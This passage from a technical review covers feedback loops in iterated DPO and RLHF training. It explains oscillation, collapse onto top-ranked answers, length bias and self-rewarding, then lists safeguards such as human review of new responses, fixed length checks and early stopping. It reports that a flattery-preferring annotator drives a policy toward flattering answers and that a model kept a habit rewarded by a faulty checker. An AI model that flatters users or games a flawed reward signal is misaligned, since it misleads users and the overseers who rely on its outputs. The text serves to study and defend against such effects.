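$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

With 80% preferences, so that $a = 0.3$, and fully on-policy sampling at $\beta = 0.1$, the second term alone is 3, so the policy oscillates even if the developer never changes the reference. Taking half of the samples from a fixed source reduces the term to 0.75, and oscillation near the compromise then requires $\alpha$ above 0.5. Keeping sampling fully on-policy but raising $\beta$ to 0.5 reduces the term to 0.12, and oscillation then requires $\alpha$ above about 0.94. A separate theorem guarantees convergence from any starting policy, but under stricter conditions. In the example with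 $\beta = 0.5$, it applies only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.48.

If the annotator ranks responses consistently, the greater danger is that the policy collapses onto the top-ranked response, as described earlier. An annotator who slightly prefers flattery can therefore lead the policy to concentrate on flattering answers. Mixing in samples from a diverse fixed source does not remove this tendency.

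The paper tested these predictions on thousands of four-response preference tables built from human ratings. It simulated 3,000 rounds without training a language model. Developers typically run only a few, so the results are more useful for identifying risky settings than for estimating how much variety a real model would lose.

### Length, style and self-judging

Answer length is a more practical measure of how annotator preferences build up. Geng and colleagues found that, after a single round of DPO, a model trained on GPT-4o's labels gave answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on labels that simply favoured the larger model's response. They suspect that GPT-4o's known preference for longer answers caused the difference.

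A judge can also make a model's responses too short. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) used repeated rounds of DPO to make a model's writing sound more like speech. The judge chose the shorter response in 68% of the pairs with an agreed verdict, and the model's answers shrank too far. Limiting the length difference within pairs to 30 characters removed the direct length cue, but the answers still shrank to 170 characters because training still favoured a colloquial style, which tends to be brief.

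*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can redirect optimisation towards others. It cites a finding that DPO's implicit reward correlates only weakly with length on the original preference data but substantially on the trained policy's own responses, so checking the original pairs could miss length bias. Length-adjusted benchmarks don't fully correct for this bias either. One model's adjusted AlpacaEval win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

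When a model judges its own answers, the annotator and the policy may share the same errors. In an extreme case that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses, the reward is simply the response's log probability under the current policy. If each round solves the RLHF objective exactly with the latest policy as the reference, then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$, probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for three responses become 66%, 24% and 11% after one round, and 98%, 2% and 0.1% after three. The result is the same whether the first response is good or bad, because no outside information enters the loop. The loop can improve a model whose most likely answer is usually its best, but it can't correct a confident mistake. A model that follows written instructions to judge its answers may do better, since judging can be easier than writing, but its misconceptions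 can still end up in the labels.

### Safeguards for the loop

An occasional judgement from a better annotator can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect one every tenth step mostly prevented accuracy from levelling off too early, but they had to use it every second step to prevent a collapse. The model usually kept the rewarded habit but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Most developers have no perfect checker, so careful human labels on a sample of new responses would be the nearest substitute.

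Using several annotators helps only if their errors differ. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from all rounds was little better than using the latest one when each model had 70 million parameters. With 160 million parameters, averaging the models or taking their lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the data. All of these models learned from the same gold labels, so comparing them could not reveal a bias in those labels.

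Human review of new responses is more likely to reveal such a bias. In the maths review by Rao and colleagues, AI judges flagged at most half as many false positives as human reviewers did, although the two groups reviewed different samples. An AI judge would therefore be a poor replacement for human review. Reviewing just 300 answers was enough to show a serious problem.

Simple automatic checks also help. In the spoken-style experiment, a length range fixed in advance caught the shrinking answers before any human evaluation. Adding a supervised term to the DPO loss then restored the length. With a weight of 0.3, answers grew back to 246 characters but lost the spoken style, while a weight of 0.1 gave 213 characters and kept the style. The length penalty that Chen and colleagues use, a fixed deduction for each token, would make overly short answers even shorter, so the developer must first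 measure whether the annotator favours short or long answers.

Discarding uncertain judgements can help when the annotator is weak but its confidence tracks its accuracy. Ye and colleagues reached 36% accuracy after one round of DPO with the 15% of comparisons in which their classifier was most confident, and 32% with all of them. Filtering by confidence would not remove systematic errors that the annotator makes with high confidence.

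Stopping early limits how often the loop can repeat an error. Llama's score with 16 samples was 21.5 after one round and 20.7 after four. With the corrupted answer key, the score peaked in the third round, while DPO under weak supervision was best after the first round. No fixed number of rounds would have suited all three. A developer therefore needs a held-out test that doesn't depend on the training annotator. The developer should also save every round's model, because Wolf and colleagues found that further training often failed to restore a policy that had already overoptimised.
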